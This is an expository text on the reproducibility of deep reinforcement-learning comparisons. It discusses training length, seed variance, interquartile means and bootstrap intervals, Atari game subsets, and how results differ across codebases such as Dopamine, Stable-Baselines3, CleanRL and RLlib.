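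Ranking agents by final score or by average score over training can give different results. *DR3* (2021) compares CQL, an agent that learns from recorded games without playing, with a version of CQL that adds a penalty called DR3 during training. In *Q\*bert*, plain CQL had the higher final score, 10,596 to 9,606, but the version with DR3 had the higher average over 20 checkpoints, 10,831 to 9,552. With five runs each, the gap in final scores is about one standard error, so plain CQL's lead on that measure may be luck. Both measures gave the same ranking in the other four games of the test, but in *Seaquest* DR3's advantage was 12% by final score and 169% by average.

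### Scores from training and from test games

Averaging scores from the last training episodes relies on the agent playing about as well while learning as it does in test games. Castro and colleagues' comparison suggests this is roughly true at Dopamine's default epsilon values. Skipping the test games also saves time, because they add 125,000 steps to each iteration of 250,000 training steps.

This may not hold at higher values of epsilon. If one random action in 50 is fatal, an agent that otherwise plays safely has about a 98% chance of surviving a minute at an epsilon of 0.001, 84% at 0.01 and 17% at DQN's original training value of 0.1. In such a game, even Dopamine's default values would produce a visible gap between training and evaluation.

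A training score also averages over many versions of the agent, while a test score measures one frozen version. At Dopamine's default rate of one update every four steps, the network changes 62,500 times during an iteration. If the agent is improving quickly, the training score lags behind.

### A fixed length or one that fits the question

The main argument for a fixed length is that it stops researchers from choosing one that favours their own algorithm. In the invented example at the start of this section, A's developers could stop training at 10 million frames and B's at 200 million, and each group would publish results showing its own algorithm ahead. A standard length also allows comparison with published scores, which is why Machado and colleagues kept DQN's 200 million frames.

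Castro agrees with Patterson and colleagues that the length of training should depend on the scientific question. A study of how fast agents learn needs short runs, but testing whether they remain stable takes long ones. It also matters whether the learning curves have levelled off, which happens at different times in different games. He asks authors to state the training length and explain how it relates to their question. One of his examples is BBF, an agent built for Atari 100k, whose developers also trained it for longer to check that it would keep improving.

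A fixed length can also waste computing time. Machado and colleagues found statistically significant improvement between 100 and 200 million frames in only 22 of 60 games for Sarsa(λ) and 18 for DQN. They caution that five runs of DQN may be too few to detect smaller gains.

A sensible compromise is to choose the training length before seeing any results, justify it by the research question, and publish the whole learning curve. Readers can then see whether the curves cross and compare the agents at any earlier point. But the first 10 million frames of a long run are not a substitute for a run of 10 million frames, because the experimenter chose the settings for the long run and may have tied the epsilon schedule to its length. Finding out which algorithm is better at 10 million frames requires tuning and training both for that length.

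## Random seeds, choice of games and statistics

Two runs of the same algorithm under the same protocol end with different scores because each run uses different random initial weights, exploratory actions and training batches. Before attributing a change in ranking to the protocol, experimenters have to rule out these random differences as the cause.

With few runs, chance alone reverses rankings quite often. Suppose that A is truly 10% better than B under each of two protocols, and that single runs have a standard deviation of 20% of the average. Dopamine's plots use five runs of each algorithm. With that many, the gap between the two averages has a standard error of 20% × √(2/5), or 12.6%, so B comes out ahead in about 21% of experiments. A researcher who compares A and B once under each protocol will see the winner change about a third of the time, even though the protocol has no effect.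 With 32 runs of each algorithm, the winner changes about 4% of the time.

Giving every algorithm the same fixed seeds can still make a comparison unfair, because those seeds may suit one algorithm better than the others. Fixed seeds may not even reproduce a run. Agarwal and colleagues trained Data-Efficient Rainbow with 100 seeds, trained it again with the same 100, and found little correlation between the two sets of scores. They attribute this to graphics processors, which do not always carry out a calculation in the same way.

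### Ten identical runs

In the best-known demonstration, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times to make a simulated cheetah run, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test over the whole of training gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016.

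Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and in a few of those splits the two groups will look very different by chance. The experiment therefore shows that averages of five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. This still mattered a great deal at the time, because, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out, Henderson and colleagues had used five seeds or fewer, and so had every deep reinforcement-learning paper they reviewed. Some groups had also reported only their best few runs.

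Large gaps between algorithms can be uncertain too. On a walking task, Henderson and colleagues measured a 44% lead for ACKTR over DDPG, with a 95% confidence interval from −81% to 112%.

### The interquartile mean

A benchmark with dozens of games needs a summary that a few lucky runs cannot dominate. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean (IQM). To calculate it, one pools the normalised scores of all runs in all games, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. Take an invented agent with four runs in each of two games:

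| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Game 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The eight scores, in order, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 4.5. The interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the two lowest and the two highest and averages the rest, giving (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.55. The ordinary mean is 1.0, and more than half of it comes from the run that scored 4.5. If that run had scored 1.5, the mean would be 0.625 and the IQM would still be 0.55.

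The median, which most Atari papers report, is also robust to outliers, but it ignores too much of the data. An agent could score zero in nearly half of the games without lowering its median, whereas its interquartile mean (IQM) would fall sharply.

The IQM discards the worst quarter of the runs, and Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, prefer the plain mean for this reason. Those runs matter to anyone who needs an algorithm that works reliably on every problem.

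### The stratified bootstrap

An IQM of 0.55 from eight runs would probably have been a different number with eight other runs. The stratified bootstrap estimates how different, using only the scores already collected:

1. Draw four scores at random from game 1, putting each one back before the next draw. Do the same for game 2.
2. Calculate the IQM of the eight drawn scores.
3. Repeat this many times. Agarwal and colleagues use 50,000 repetitions.
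4. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% confidence interval.

One draw might be 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 from game 1 and 0.2, 0.9, 4.5 and 4.5 from game 2, which gives an IQM of 0.525. Another might be 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 from game 1 and 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 4.5 from game 2, which gives 0.725. "Stratified" means that every draw includes a fixed number of scores from each game. Otherwise, some draws would consist mostly of scores from the easier game.

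Eight scores are too few to say much about this agent. Working through all 65,536 possible draws, which is feasible with so small a sample, gives an interval from 0.25 to about 1.58. The outlier does not affect the IQM itself, but it widens the interval because some draws include it three or four times.

Researchers disagree about how many runs the bootstrap needs. Agarwal and colleagues checked it against 200 runs of Data-Efficient Rainbow on each of 26 games. Its confidence intervals were about right with ten runs per game and too narrow with three. For the average score in a single game, the bootstrap needed at least 20 to 30 runs, because it could not use runs from other games.

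Jordan and colleagues set a much higher minimum, concluding that nobody should rely on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs per task. They ran eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 small tasks, treated those results as the truth, and drew 1,000 simulated experiments of each size from them. Their test was stricter, because the intervals for all eight algorithms had to be right at the same time, and they measured each algorithm's score relative to the others'. Ten runs per game are probably enough to describe one agent, but ranking eight agents takes many more.

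A hundred runs in each of 57 games, at five days per run, would take one graphics processor 78 years for a single algorithm.

### What 100 runs did to published rankings

Agarwal and colleagues applied these methods to Atari 100k, where most papers had reported medians from three or five runs. They trained six agents 100 times on each of the 26 games, for a total of 15,600 runs, and then drew small samples from the results to see what a typical paper might have found.

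The medians varied so much that a researcher would need 50 to 100 runs to estimate them precisely. Detecting a true 25% improvement of one agent over another by comparing medians would take about 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% improvement would take about 100. Comparing interquartile means (IQMs) would take considerably fewer runs.

The median is also biased when there are few runs, meaning that its expected value depends on the number of runs. For an agent called SPR, the expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, while SPR's advantage over DrQ(ε) was only 0.08. Two papers that use different numbers of runs could therefore report different medians for the same agent, even on average.

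Several published comparisons looked different afterwards:

- OTR, another agent built on Rainbow, had a higher published median than Data-Efficient Rainbow. The larger sample suggests that Data-Efficient Rainbow may be the better of the two.
- CURL's developers had reported the best of ten evaluations during training and compared it with ordinary scores for Data-Efficient Rainbow. When Agarwal and colleagues scored Data-Efficient Rainbow in the same generous way, it far exceeded CURL's published result.
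- SUNRISE's developers had tried eight settings and kept the best for each game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving Data-Efficient Rainbow eight "settings" that were all identical. Picking the luckiest of the eight reproduced much of SUNRISE's improvement.

More runs would not have corrected the comparisons with CURL and SUNRISE, because their scoring rules would let chance variation inflate the scores in every repetition of the experiment.

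Rankings from full-length runs also looked less secure. When DQN used the Adam optimiser, its interval overlapped substantially with C51's over 55 games with five runs each, although researchers generally consider C51 much better than DQN. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two agents are equal, and the proper check is an interval for the difference between them. The order of some agents also depended on whether the summary was the median or the IQM.

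### A narrow interval around scattered runs

A confidence interval describes how precisely the average is known. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so the interval shrinks towards zero as runs accumulate, even though the runs stay as scattered as before. Readers often mistake a narrow interval for a sign that the runs agreed.

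For *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC) 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks and scored every run by its average return over all of training. Only about 32% of the resulting sets of scores were compatible with a normal distribution. The others tended to be lopsided or have two peaks.

The usual "average ± standard deviation" works especially badly when the distribution of results has two peaks. On a task where the agent must swing a pendulum upright, around 30% of PPO runs failed, and the band of one standard deviation around the average did not extend low enough to include them. Averages of five runs would also be erratic, because with a 30% failure rate about one in six groups of five would contain no failures and another one in six would contain three or more. Something similar may have happened with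 the ten cheetah runs.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose a measure that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

min-max IPR-90 = (95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The measure gives the range covered by the middle 90% of runs, as a share of the task's full scale. Where the limits of the scale were unknown, the highest and lowest observed scores were used. In the supervised-learning experiments, such as image classification, the measure never exceeded 5%. For control tasks that all the tested algorithms could at least partly learn, it averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC.

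They also ran DQN and Rainbow 100 times on each of five Atari games, with sticky actions. The averages over the five games, as percentages of each game's scale:

| | DQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 11.05 | 48.84 |
| Median | 23.24 | 56.71 |
| 95th percentile | 28.44 | 63.15 |
| Range of the middle 90% | 17.39 | 14.31 |

DQN's standard deviation averaged 5.33 points, so the 95% confidence interval for its average in a typical game would be about 2 points wide, while the middle 90% of its runs covered more than 17 points. A plot that shaded only the confidence interval would understate the spread between runs by a factor of about eight.

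Rainbow improved scores much more than consistency. Its poor runs beat DQN's good ones, so even a single run of each agent would usually have ranked them correctly on these games. The number of runs an experiment needs therefore depends on the size of the gap between the agents' scores. Five runs may be plenty to compare DQN with Rainbow here but far too few to compare IQN with C51.

The percentile range takes many runs to estimate. With five runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles are practically the worst and best runs, as Tanaka and Mahmood more or less concede. They argue that the range would still describe the observed scores more faithfully than a standard deviation.

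### Which games

More runs do not help if the ranking of algorithms depends on the choice of games. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games, using the IQM, bootstrap intervals and five seeds per game, and found that the ranking changed dramatically between subsets. A paper that tested only one subset could have followed every statistical recommendation and still have misled readers about the other games.

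Henderson and colleagues found the same problem in robot control. Average scores of four algorithms, with five runs each:

| Task | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 | 3,888 | 1,255 | 3,043 |
| Hopper | 1,632 | 2,546 | 2,965 | 2,715 |
| Walker2d | 1,582 | 2,285 | 3,072 | 2,926 |
| Swimmer | 31 | 50 | 214 | 107 |

DDPG comes first on HalfCheetah and last on everything else, while TRPO does the reverse. Henderson and colleagues connect this with the physics of the tasks. The cheetah is fairly stable, but the hopper falls over easily, so DDPG's exploration leads to sudden failures there. They call it unfair to report DDPG's results on HalfCheetah alone.

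In Swimmer, an agent can earn about 130 points by curling up and flailing without swimming, so a rising learning curve may not mean that it is learning to swim. Henderson and colleagues recommend showing videos of trained agents as well as their scores.

### Atari-5

Testing all 57 games avoids having to choose a subset but costs too much for most groups. In *Atari-5*, Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) looked for five games that could stand in for the rest. They collected published scores for 62 algorithms, each tested on at least 40 games, and put the normalised scores on a logarithmic scale so that games with enormous scores would not dominate. For each of the roughly 4 million possible sets of five games, they fitted a weighted sum of the five scores to predict an algorithm's median score over the full benchmark. They kept the set that best predicted the medians of algorithms left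 out of the fitting.

The best set of games was *Battle Zone*, *Double Dunk*, *Name This Game*, *Phoenix* and *Q\*bert*, which Tanaka and Mahmood used. Predictions from these five games are typically within about 10% of the true median. The seven games in the original DQN paper give an error of 39%, compared with 27% for *Name This Game* alone.

No subset of games can preserve the order of algorithms perfectly, because two algorithms that differ only in an omitted game will tie. Aitchison and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for any weighted sum with no negative weights: an algorithm that does at least as well as another in every game cannot get a lower subset score. The guarantee does not apply when each algorithm wins some games, which is usually the case with serious competitors.

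In practice the order holds when the gaps are large:

| Algorithm | True median | Atari-5 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 2,041% | 2,091% |
| Agent57 | 1,975% | 1,817% |
| Ape-X | 434% | 475% |
| IQN | 237% | 215% |
| Rainbow | 227% | 225% |

Atari-5 reverses the order of IQN and Rainbow because the 4% gap between them is smaller than its usual error. In another paper's results, which Aitchison and colleagues used as a test, IQN's median was 129% and C51's was 109%, but the Atari-5 estimates were 95% for IQN and 96% for C51. The order of these same agents is in question in the Dopamine comparison, so Atari-5 would not be a good way to determine it.

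Results on the five games also give little indication of performance on games that need long, deliberate exploration, which Aitchison and colleagues advise testing separately. Because they chose the games to predict the median, the subset shares the median's weaknesses.

The main advantage of testing on a few games is that it leaves computing time for more runs of each. Five runs in each of 57 games make 285 runs, the same total as 57 runs in each of five games. More runs per game reduce the effect of random seeds on the results, but the choice of games introduces a fixed error that repetition cannot remove.

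### Whether to rank algorithms at all

Castro wants researchers to focus less on overall scores and more on individual games. He would like papers to report which games a method helps on, whether those games have something in common, and whether the gains persist when the hyperparameters change. An overall score shows none of this, and he doubts that it means much, since rankings depend on the settings, the training length and the games.

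Jordan and colleagues object mainly that ranking algorithms reliably takes too much computation and does not explain why the best one wins. In their tests, identifying the best of several algorithms took hundreds or thousands of runs per task unless one dominated everywhere. Of the 144 experimental papers they counted at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, 91% compared performance and only 35% tested how an algorithm works.

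Jordan and colleagues give an example of such a test for exploration. An agent moves through four connected rooms with two goals, a nearby one worth 5 points and a distant one worth 10. Some agents earned a bonus for rarely tried actions, while others began episodes in places they had seldom visited. The researchers asked whether these methods improve the agent's behaviour everywhere or only along its usual route. Over 100 runs, they measured how far the agent's actual value function was from the best possible one across all positions. Starting in rarely visited places improved behaviour across much larger areas, although no method came close to the best values. Researchers can use that finding to design other algorithms, and the experiment is small enough to repeat many times.

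But someone choosing an algorithm for a new problem cannot use a list of 57 separate results without weighing them somehow. Agarwal and colleagues note that algorithms were difficult to compare without some aggregate measure on a set of robot-control tasks where none consistently came first. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls benchmark experiments brittle but says that benchmarks help coordinate research and expose failures. Jordan and colleagues also see a use for benchmarks, as a check that an idea works outside a small controlled experiment.

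Per-game analysis has statistical drawbacks that its supporters tend to overlook. Two identical agents compared on 57 games at the usual 5% significance threshold will appear to differ on about three of them. The bootstrap also needs more runs for a single game than for a whole benchmark. With five seeds, an agent's win in *Seaquest* and loss in *Asterix* may well be due to luck. Castro's advice is safest when researchers state beforehand which games a method should help in and test that prediction with new runs.

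The dispute is partly about who will use the results. In Agarwal and colleagues' analysis of runs of 200 million frames, IQN more often scored above twice the human level, while Rainbow more often cleared lower thresholds. A user who wants exceptional scores would choose IQN, and one who wants to avoid poor scores would choose Rainbow. No single ranking can serve both users, but each can calculate the summary that fits their purpose if researchers publish the score for every run, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

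## One algorithm in several codebases, and what shared baselines have achieved

Two programs can implement the same algorithm with the same hyperparameters and still produce agents of very different quality. A paper's formulas and list of settings leave many small decisions to the programmer, such as how to fill the stack of images at the start of an episode. Someone who compares algorithms from different codebases is therefore also comparing those decisions.

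Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO with code from three sources, using the same network size each time. The table gives average scores and standard errors over five runs, with ACKTR for comparison:

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, its developers' code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |
| ACKTR, OpenAI Baselines | 1,608 ± 66 | 2,691 ± 231 |

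On Hopper, TRPO scores higher than ACKTR with two of the codebases and lower with the third. OpenAI's version of TRPO is the best of the three on Hopper and the worst on HalfCheetah, so no single codebase is best on both tasks. Henderson and colleagues left most other settings at their defaults, so some of these gaps may come from default values rather than code.

In 2020, Engstrom and others examined how code-level choices affect PPO and TRPO. A 2022 guide by Huang and others covers 37 implementation details of PPO.

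### Five versions of DQN

The most thorough comparison of codebases is by Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They first looked for papers that treated different implementations of an algorithm as equivalent, and found 23, published between 2017 and 2024. One of these used different versions of soft actor-critic for its single-agent and multi-agent experiments, so the small differences it reports between the two could come from the code. (The 23 papers are examples. They do not show how common the practice is.)

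In a pilot study, Hundal and colleagues trained DQN from five codebases, including their own, on three Atari games. They trained five agents per game with each codebase, using the same hyperparameters throughout. They had trouble installing the original DQN code, so their reference was Dopamine's version, which DQN's developers had vouched for. Most of the other versions scored lower or varied more between runs.

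They then read the code and found two differences between Dopamine and Stable-Baselines3. One occurs at the start of an episode, when there are not yet four images to stack. Dopamine fills the gaps with blank images, while Stable-Baselines3 repeats an image it already has. This affects only the first three decisions of each episode.

The other difference is that Stable-Baselines3 starts lowering epsilon immediately, while Dopamine waits until the warm-up is over. Hundal and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the two learning curves rise at different rates, but they report no test of it. With DQN's published settings, the wait adds about 45,000 random actions, less than 1% of the total in a full run. That could shift the early part of a curve but seems too little to explain a lasting gap.

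### Five versions of PPO

The main experiment used PPO instead of DQN because PPO has no large replay memory and so needs much less computer memory. The servers could train eight PPO agents at once but only two DQN agents. The experiment used the original PPO implementation, from OpenAI Baselines, and those from RLlib, Stable-Baselines3, Tianshou and CleanRL. All five used nearly the same hyperparameters as PPO's original paper. Running each implementation five times on each of 56 games made 1,400 runs.

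The method is a form of differential testing, in which software engineers give two programs the same input and check whether the outputs match. Training is random, so Hundal and colleagues compared bootstrap intervals over many runs instead of single outputs.

With Stable-Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines, half of the runs reached superhuman scores. With RLlib and Tianshou, fewer than 15% did. Average scores in six of the games, with random play for comparison:

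| Game | Random play | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | RLlib | Tianshou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | −20.7 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 20.5 | −19.9 | 20.8 |
| *Boxing* | 0.1 | 93.6 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 1.9 | 89.6 |
| *Freeway* | 0.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.1 | 12.8 | 33.0 |
| *Alien* | 228 | 1,395 | 1,609 | 1,752 | 290 | 33 |
| *Battle Zone* | 2,360 | 23,426 | 19,256 | 20,734 | 3,486 | 3.9 |
| *Atlantis* | 12,850 | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 29,882 | 632 |

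Tianshou's scores look more like a recording problem than bad play. They roughly match those of the best codebases in *Pong*, *Boxing* and *Freeway*, where rewards are single points, but fall far below random play in games with large rewards. Recording clipped rewards instead of game points would produce this pattern. Hundal and colleagues do not propose this explanation, but they report that Tianshou's developers traced the discrepancy to a misleading code example in their repository. If the recorded rewards were clipped, the agents may have played far better than the 15% figure suggests.

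RLlib's agents seem to have learned little, since they score close to random play even in *Pong*. Hundal and colleagues did not find the cause and concede that they may have configured RLlib's PPO incorrectly. But they are specialists who followed the library's own examples, so other users could easily make the same mistake.

### Differences among the three better versions

Over all 56 games, the three better codebases performed about equally well, but their averages differed significantly at the 5% level in nine individual games. Chance alone would produce about three such differences. Under a stricter threshold that allows for 56 tests (p below 0.0009), the differences were still significant in *Atlantis*, *Chopper Command*, *Double Dunk* and *Krull*.

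One cause was the cap on episode length. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL relied on Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Gym, which stopped episodes after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play. Baselines relied on the older Gym, whose default limit was higher. Hundal and colleagues gave Baselines the 30-minute limit and trained it again:

| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines, 30-minute limit |
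|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Atlantis* | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| *Double Dunk* | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| *Tennis* | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |
| *Chopper Command* | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 |
| *Gopher* | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 |
| *Zaxxon* | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 |

The new limit removed the significant differences in *Atlantis*, *Double Dunk* and *Tennis*. Six games still differed, although only the difference in *Chopper Command* met the stricter threshold. An algorithm that scored 3,000 in that game would easily beat PPO from Baselines but clearly lose to PPO from CleanRL.

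The codebases also use different functions to limit the size of network updates, and Baselines averages updates over several processes. The discrepancies remained when either feature was switched off. The developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL later found two more differences, in how the programs treat time limits and restrict changes to value estimates, which could explain the discrepancies in the remaining games.

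Most of these discrepancies would have escaped a smaller test. Of the nine games, only *Double Dunk* belongs to the Atari-5 subset.

The episode limit was easy to miss because it was a default in a library underneath the PPO code. Life-loss termination is another default that is easy to miss. Castro found that it is off in Dopamine and Gymnasium but on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3. Someone who compares Dopamine's DQN with CleanRL's PPO at their default settings therefore changes the algorithm, the code and the condition for ending an episode at the same time.

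Reinforcement learning for language models has the same problem. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports that default settings differ silently between three widely used training libraries, TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. In one case, OpenRLHF users got diverging reward curves from the same seed after a minor version change in vLLM, the program that generates the model's text.

### A replication with different code

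Hundal and colleagues also asked whether a change of codebase could overturn a published conclusion. They chose a 2017 study by Islam and others, with more than 300 citations, that recommended hyperparameters for DDPG on HalfCheetah. Islam and others had not used DDPG's original code. Hundal and colleagues repeated three of the experiments with Stable-Baselines3, training five agents per setting:

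| Hyperparameter | Conclusion in 2017 | Result with Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|
| Network layers | 400 and 300 units are best | 400 and 300 do about as well as 100 and 100 |
| Reward scale | No rescaling is best | No setting is better than another |
| Batch size | 128 is best | 128 is best |

They describe two of the three outcomes as flipped, which is a strong word given that in both cases the previous winner tied rather than lost. With five runs per setting, a real but moderate advantage could also have gone undetected. Still, a reader who adopted the larger network because of the 2017 study might gain nothing from it in another codebase. The experiment tested settings for one algorithm on one task, so it does not show how often changing the code reverses a ranking of algorithms.

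### What shared runs save

Taking all the algorithms in a comparison from one shared codebase avoids many of these problems. It can also save a great deal of computation if the codebase's developers publish their results. Castro and colleagues released the training logs from 1,200 runs of Dopamine's four agents on 60 games, along with notebooks for plotting new agents against them.

Each run takes between 69 and 150 hours, so repeating all 1,200 runs would take one graphics processor between 9.5 and 20.5 years. A researcher who wants to compare a new agent with all four existing agents needs 300 new runs instead of 1,500.

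This matters most to people with little computing equipment. *Revisiting Rainbow* (Obando-Ceron and Castro, 2020) estimates that the main evidence for Rainbow took 34,200 GPU hours, excluding tuning. One GPU of the kind used cost about $6,000, roughly 20 times the average monthly minimum wage in South America.

Researchers can also reuse the code without the scores. Obando-Ceron and Castro added the three parts missing from Dopamine's version of Rainbow and repeated the original study on four small control tasks and five miniature Atari games. Training an agent on any of the control tasks took less than two hours on an ordinary processor, so they could train 100 agents per setting after ten had proved inconclusive.

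Full Rainbow was again the best overall choice. But adding only a distribution of returns to DQN sometimes made it worse, as in Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) and the miniature *Freeway*. The original study had not found this. The shared code made it easy to check the published result and find this exception.

### Borrowed scores in a recent comparison

A recent example of reusing scores is Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They introduced MR.Q, an agent meant to work on many kinds of task with one set of hyperparameters, and compared it with DQN and Rainbow on Atari games using scores from Dopamine. Their protocol matched Dopamine's only in part:

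| | MR.Q | DQN and Rainbow from Dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per game | 10 | 5 |
| Games | 57 | 55 |
| Sticky actions | Yes | Yes |
| Frames per agent step | 4 | 4 |
| Frames of training before scoring | 10 million | 10 million |
| Full length of the run | 10 million | 200 million |
| Learning updates | Every step | Every fourth step |
| Batch size | 256 | 32 |

The environment rules are mostly the same, and all three agents had the same amount of experience when scored. The paper's results table gives 10 seeds for every agent, while Dopamine released five runs, but this difference is a smaller problem than the settings.

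The more serious mismatch is that Dopamine's settings were meant for runs 20 times as long. MR.Q uses each stored transition about 256 times on average, while Dopamine's agents use theirs about eight times. MR.Q's lead over DQN and Rainbow may therefore come partly from heavier replay, which often helps in short runs. Fujimoto and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether one set of hyperparameters could work across benchmarks. Borrowed scores are a reasonable reference for that question, but they are weaker evidence that MR.Q's learning method is better than Rainbow's.

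Retraining the two baselines for 10 million frames would have taken fairly little compute. At Dopamine's speeds, five runs of each baseline on 55 games would take between 80 and 170 days on one graphics processor, or about a week on 20. The experimenters could then have given the baselines settings suited to short runs.

Their PPO scores came from new runs with Stable-Baselines3's default settings. They illustrate a different risk, which is that a baseline from a well-known library can be easy to run and describe but still weak. PPO averaged −5 in *Pong*, 9 in *Breakout* and 2,000 in *Atlantis*, where random play scores 12,850. Hundal and colleagues used the same library with settings close to those in PPO's paper and got 20.9, 418 and 881,192. The two groups may have trained for different lengths, but a score far below random play suggests that the defaults did not suit Atari. Beating this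 version of PPO is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm would beat PPO with suitable settings.

### Modular libraries, single scripts and collections of runs

Shared projects make different tasks easy. *CleanQRL* (2025), a paper describing a set of quantum reinforcement-learning programs, contrasts modular libraries, which spread an algorithm over many files and classes, with CleanRL, which puts each algorithm in a single script.

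Stable-Baselines3 is a modular library whose algorithms share code, so a correction or a mistake in a shared part affects all of them. To see exactly what PPO does, a reader has to follow the program through several files. CleanRL puts nearly all of an algorithm's code in one script, but the developers have to correct a mistake separately in every script that contains it. Dopamine is between the two, with few files but a chain of agents that inherit from one another.

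Neither design guarantees correct results. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL performed about equally well in the 56-game test, and each differed from the other implementations in some games.

Open RL Benchmark is a collection of recorded training runs from several codebases. Researchers can use it to see how the same algorithm performs in different libraries before they choose a baseline. It can also show disagreements between codebases that a single official score would hide. But researchers still have to check that the environment rules, training length and scoring method match those of their new experiment.

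### Faults that spread with a library

When many groups use the same code, they also share its mistakes. Repeating an experiment with the same library reproduces those mistakes along with the result.

*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (Gou and Lu, 2026) lists several faults that caused no error message. In one mode of Gymnasium 1.3, the recorded score of nearly every episode left out the first reward. This would hardly matter in an Atari game that starts with no reward, but in mountain car, where every step subtracts a point, it would make nearly every score one point too high. The developers fixed it in version 1.4. CleanRL, which officially uses an older version of Gymnasium, recorded no episodes with version 1.3. An early version of Tianshou dropped rewards that an agent earned during its opponent's turn.

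To test whether researchers would notice such faults, Gou and Lu introduced them deliberately. They trained PPO from Stable-Baselines3 on four simulated control tasks while corrupting some of the observations, actions, rewards or episode endings that passed between the task and the learning program. The usual check, whether the agent's score improves during training, caught at most 10% of faulty runs unless every value was wrong. Comparing the final score with those of ten clean runs caught at most 21%.

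In an extreme case, they replaced every reward with 0. The best possible score on Pendulum is 0 and all others are negative, so the training log showed a perfect score for an agent that actually scored below −1,100.

The undetected faults did little harm to the agents. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both checks, 723 produced agents that scored no more than three standard deviations below clean runs. This is fairly reassuring about small mistakes in simple tasks with frequent rewards. Gou and Lu caution that the result may not hold for agents with replay memories or image inputs, which would include DQN and its relatives.

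Faults in the recorded rewards threaten comparisons more directly. If only one of two algorithms runs in the faulty library, the difference in recorded scores looks like a difference between the algorithms. If both run in it, their ranking may still be correct, but comparisons of their scores with those from another library will be wrong.

Gou and Lu recommend keeping two records of every step, one at the environment and one at the learning program, and comparing them. In their tests, this check found every fault in the data passing between the two, and on Pendulum it added about 3% to training time. The check cannot detect a mistake inside the environment or the algorithm, such as the bug in Dopamine's first version of IQN.

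### Defaults that age

A correctly coded baseline can also become misleading, because researchers find better settings after its release. The original DQN, for example, used the RMSProp optimiser and the Huber loss. With a squared-error loss, doubling the error doubles the gradient. The Huber loss limits the gradient once the error passes a threshold, so that a few large errors cannot dominate the weight updates.

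Obando-Ceron and Castro trained DQN with each combination of the two optimisers and two losses on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. Adam with the squared error did better than RMSProp with the Huber loss in the great majority of games. With RMSProp, however, the Huber loss tended to do better than the squared error, which helps explain why DQN's developers chose it. The best loss depends on the optimiser, so testing only one change at a time could miss the best combination.

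In a later summary, Castro attributes the improvement to switching from RMSProp to Adam. But the main comparison over 60 games also changed the loss, so it does not measure the effect of the optimiser alone. The paper's appendix covers the separate combinations of optimiser and loss.

DQN was the only one of Dopamine's four agents to use RMSProp in the original defaults, so anyone who compared a new agent with the released DQN scores was using a weaker baseline than DQN could provide. The choice of optimiser may also have exaggerated the benefit of predicting a distribution of returns, since Agarwal and colleagues found that DQN with Adam came close to C51.

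Maintainers of a shared library cannot avoid this problem entirely. If they keep the old defaults, new algorithms get credit for beating an outdated baseline, but improving the defaults changes what "DQN from Dopamine" means, so old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. Keeping the old files under a version number and publishing new runs alongside them keeps the old scores usable and provides a current baseline, but takes more computation.

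### Whether comparisons have become more reproducible

The evidence that shared frameworks have reduced irreproducible comparisons is mostly that researchers use them, along with some good examples. When Hundal and colleagues surveyed 18 libraries, Dopamine had about 10,400 stars on GitHub and Stable-Baselines3 had 8,200. Researchers have also adopted Dopamine's values as conventions and its scores as baselines. This shows that people find the software useful, but a popular baseline can be unsuitable for a particular comparison, as Fujimoto and colleagues' PPO scores illustrate.

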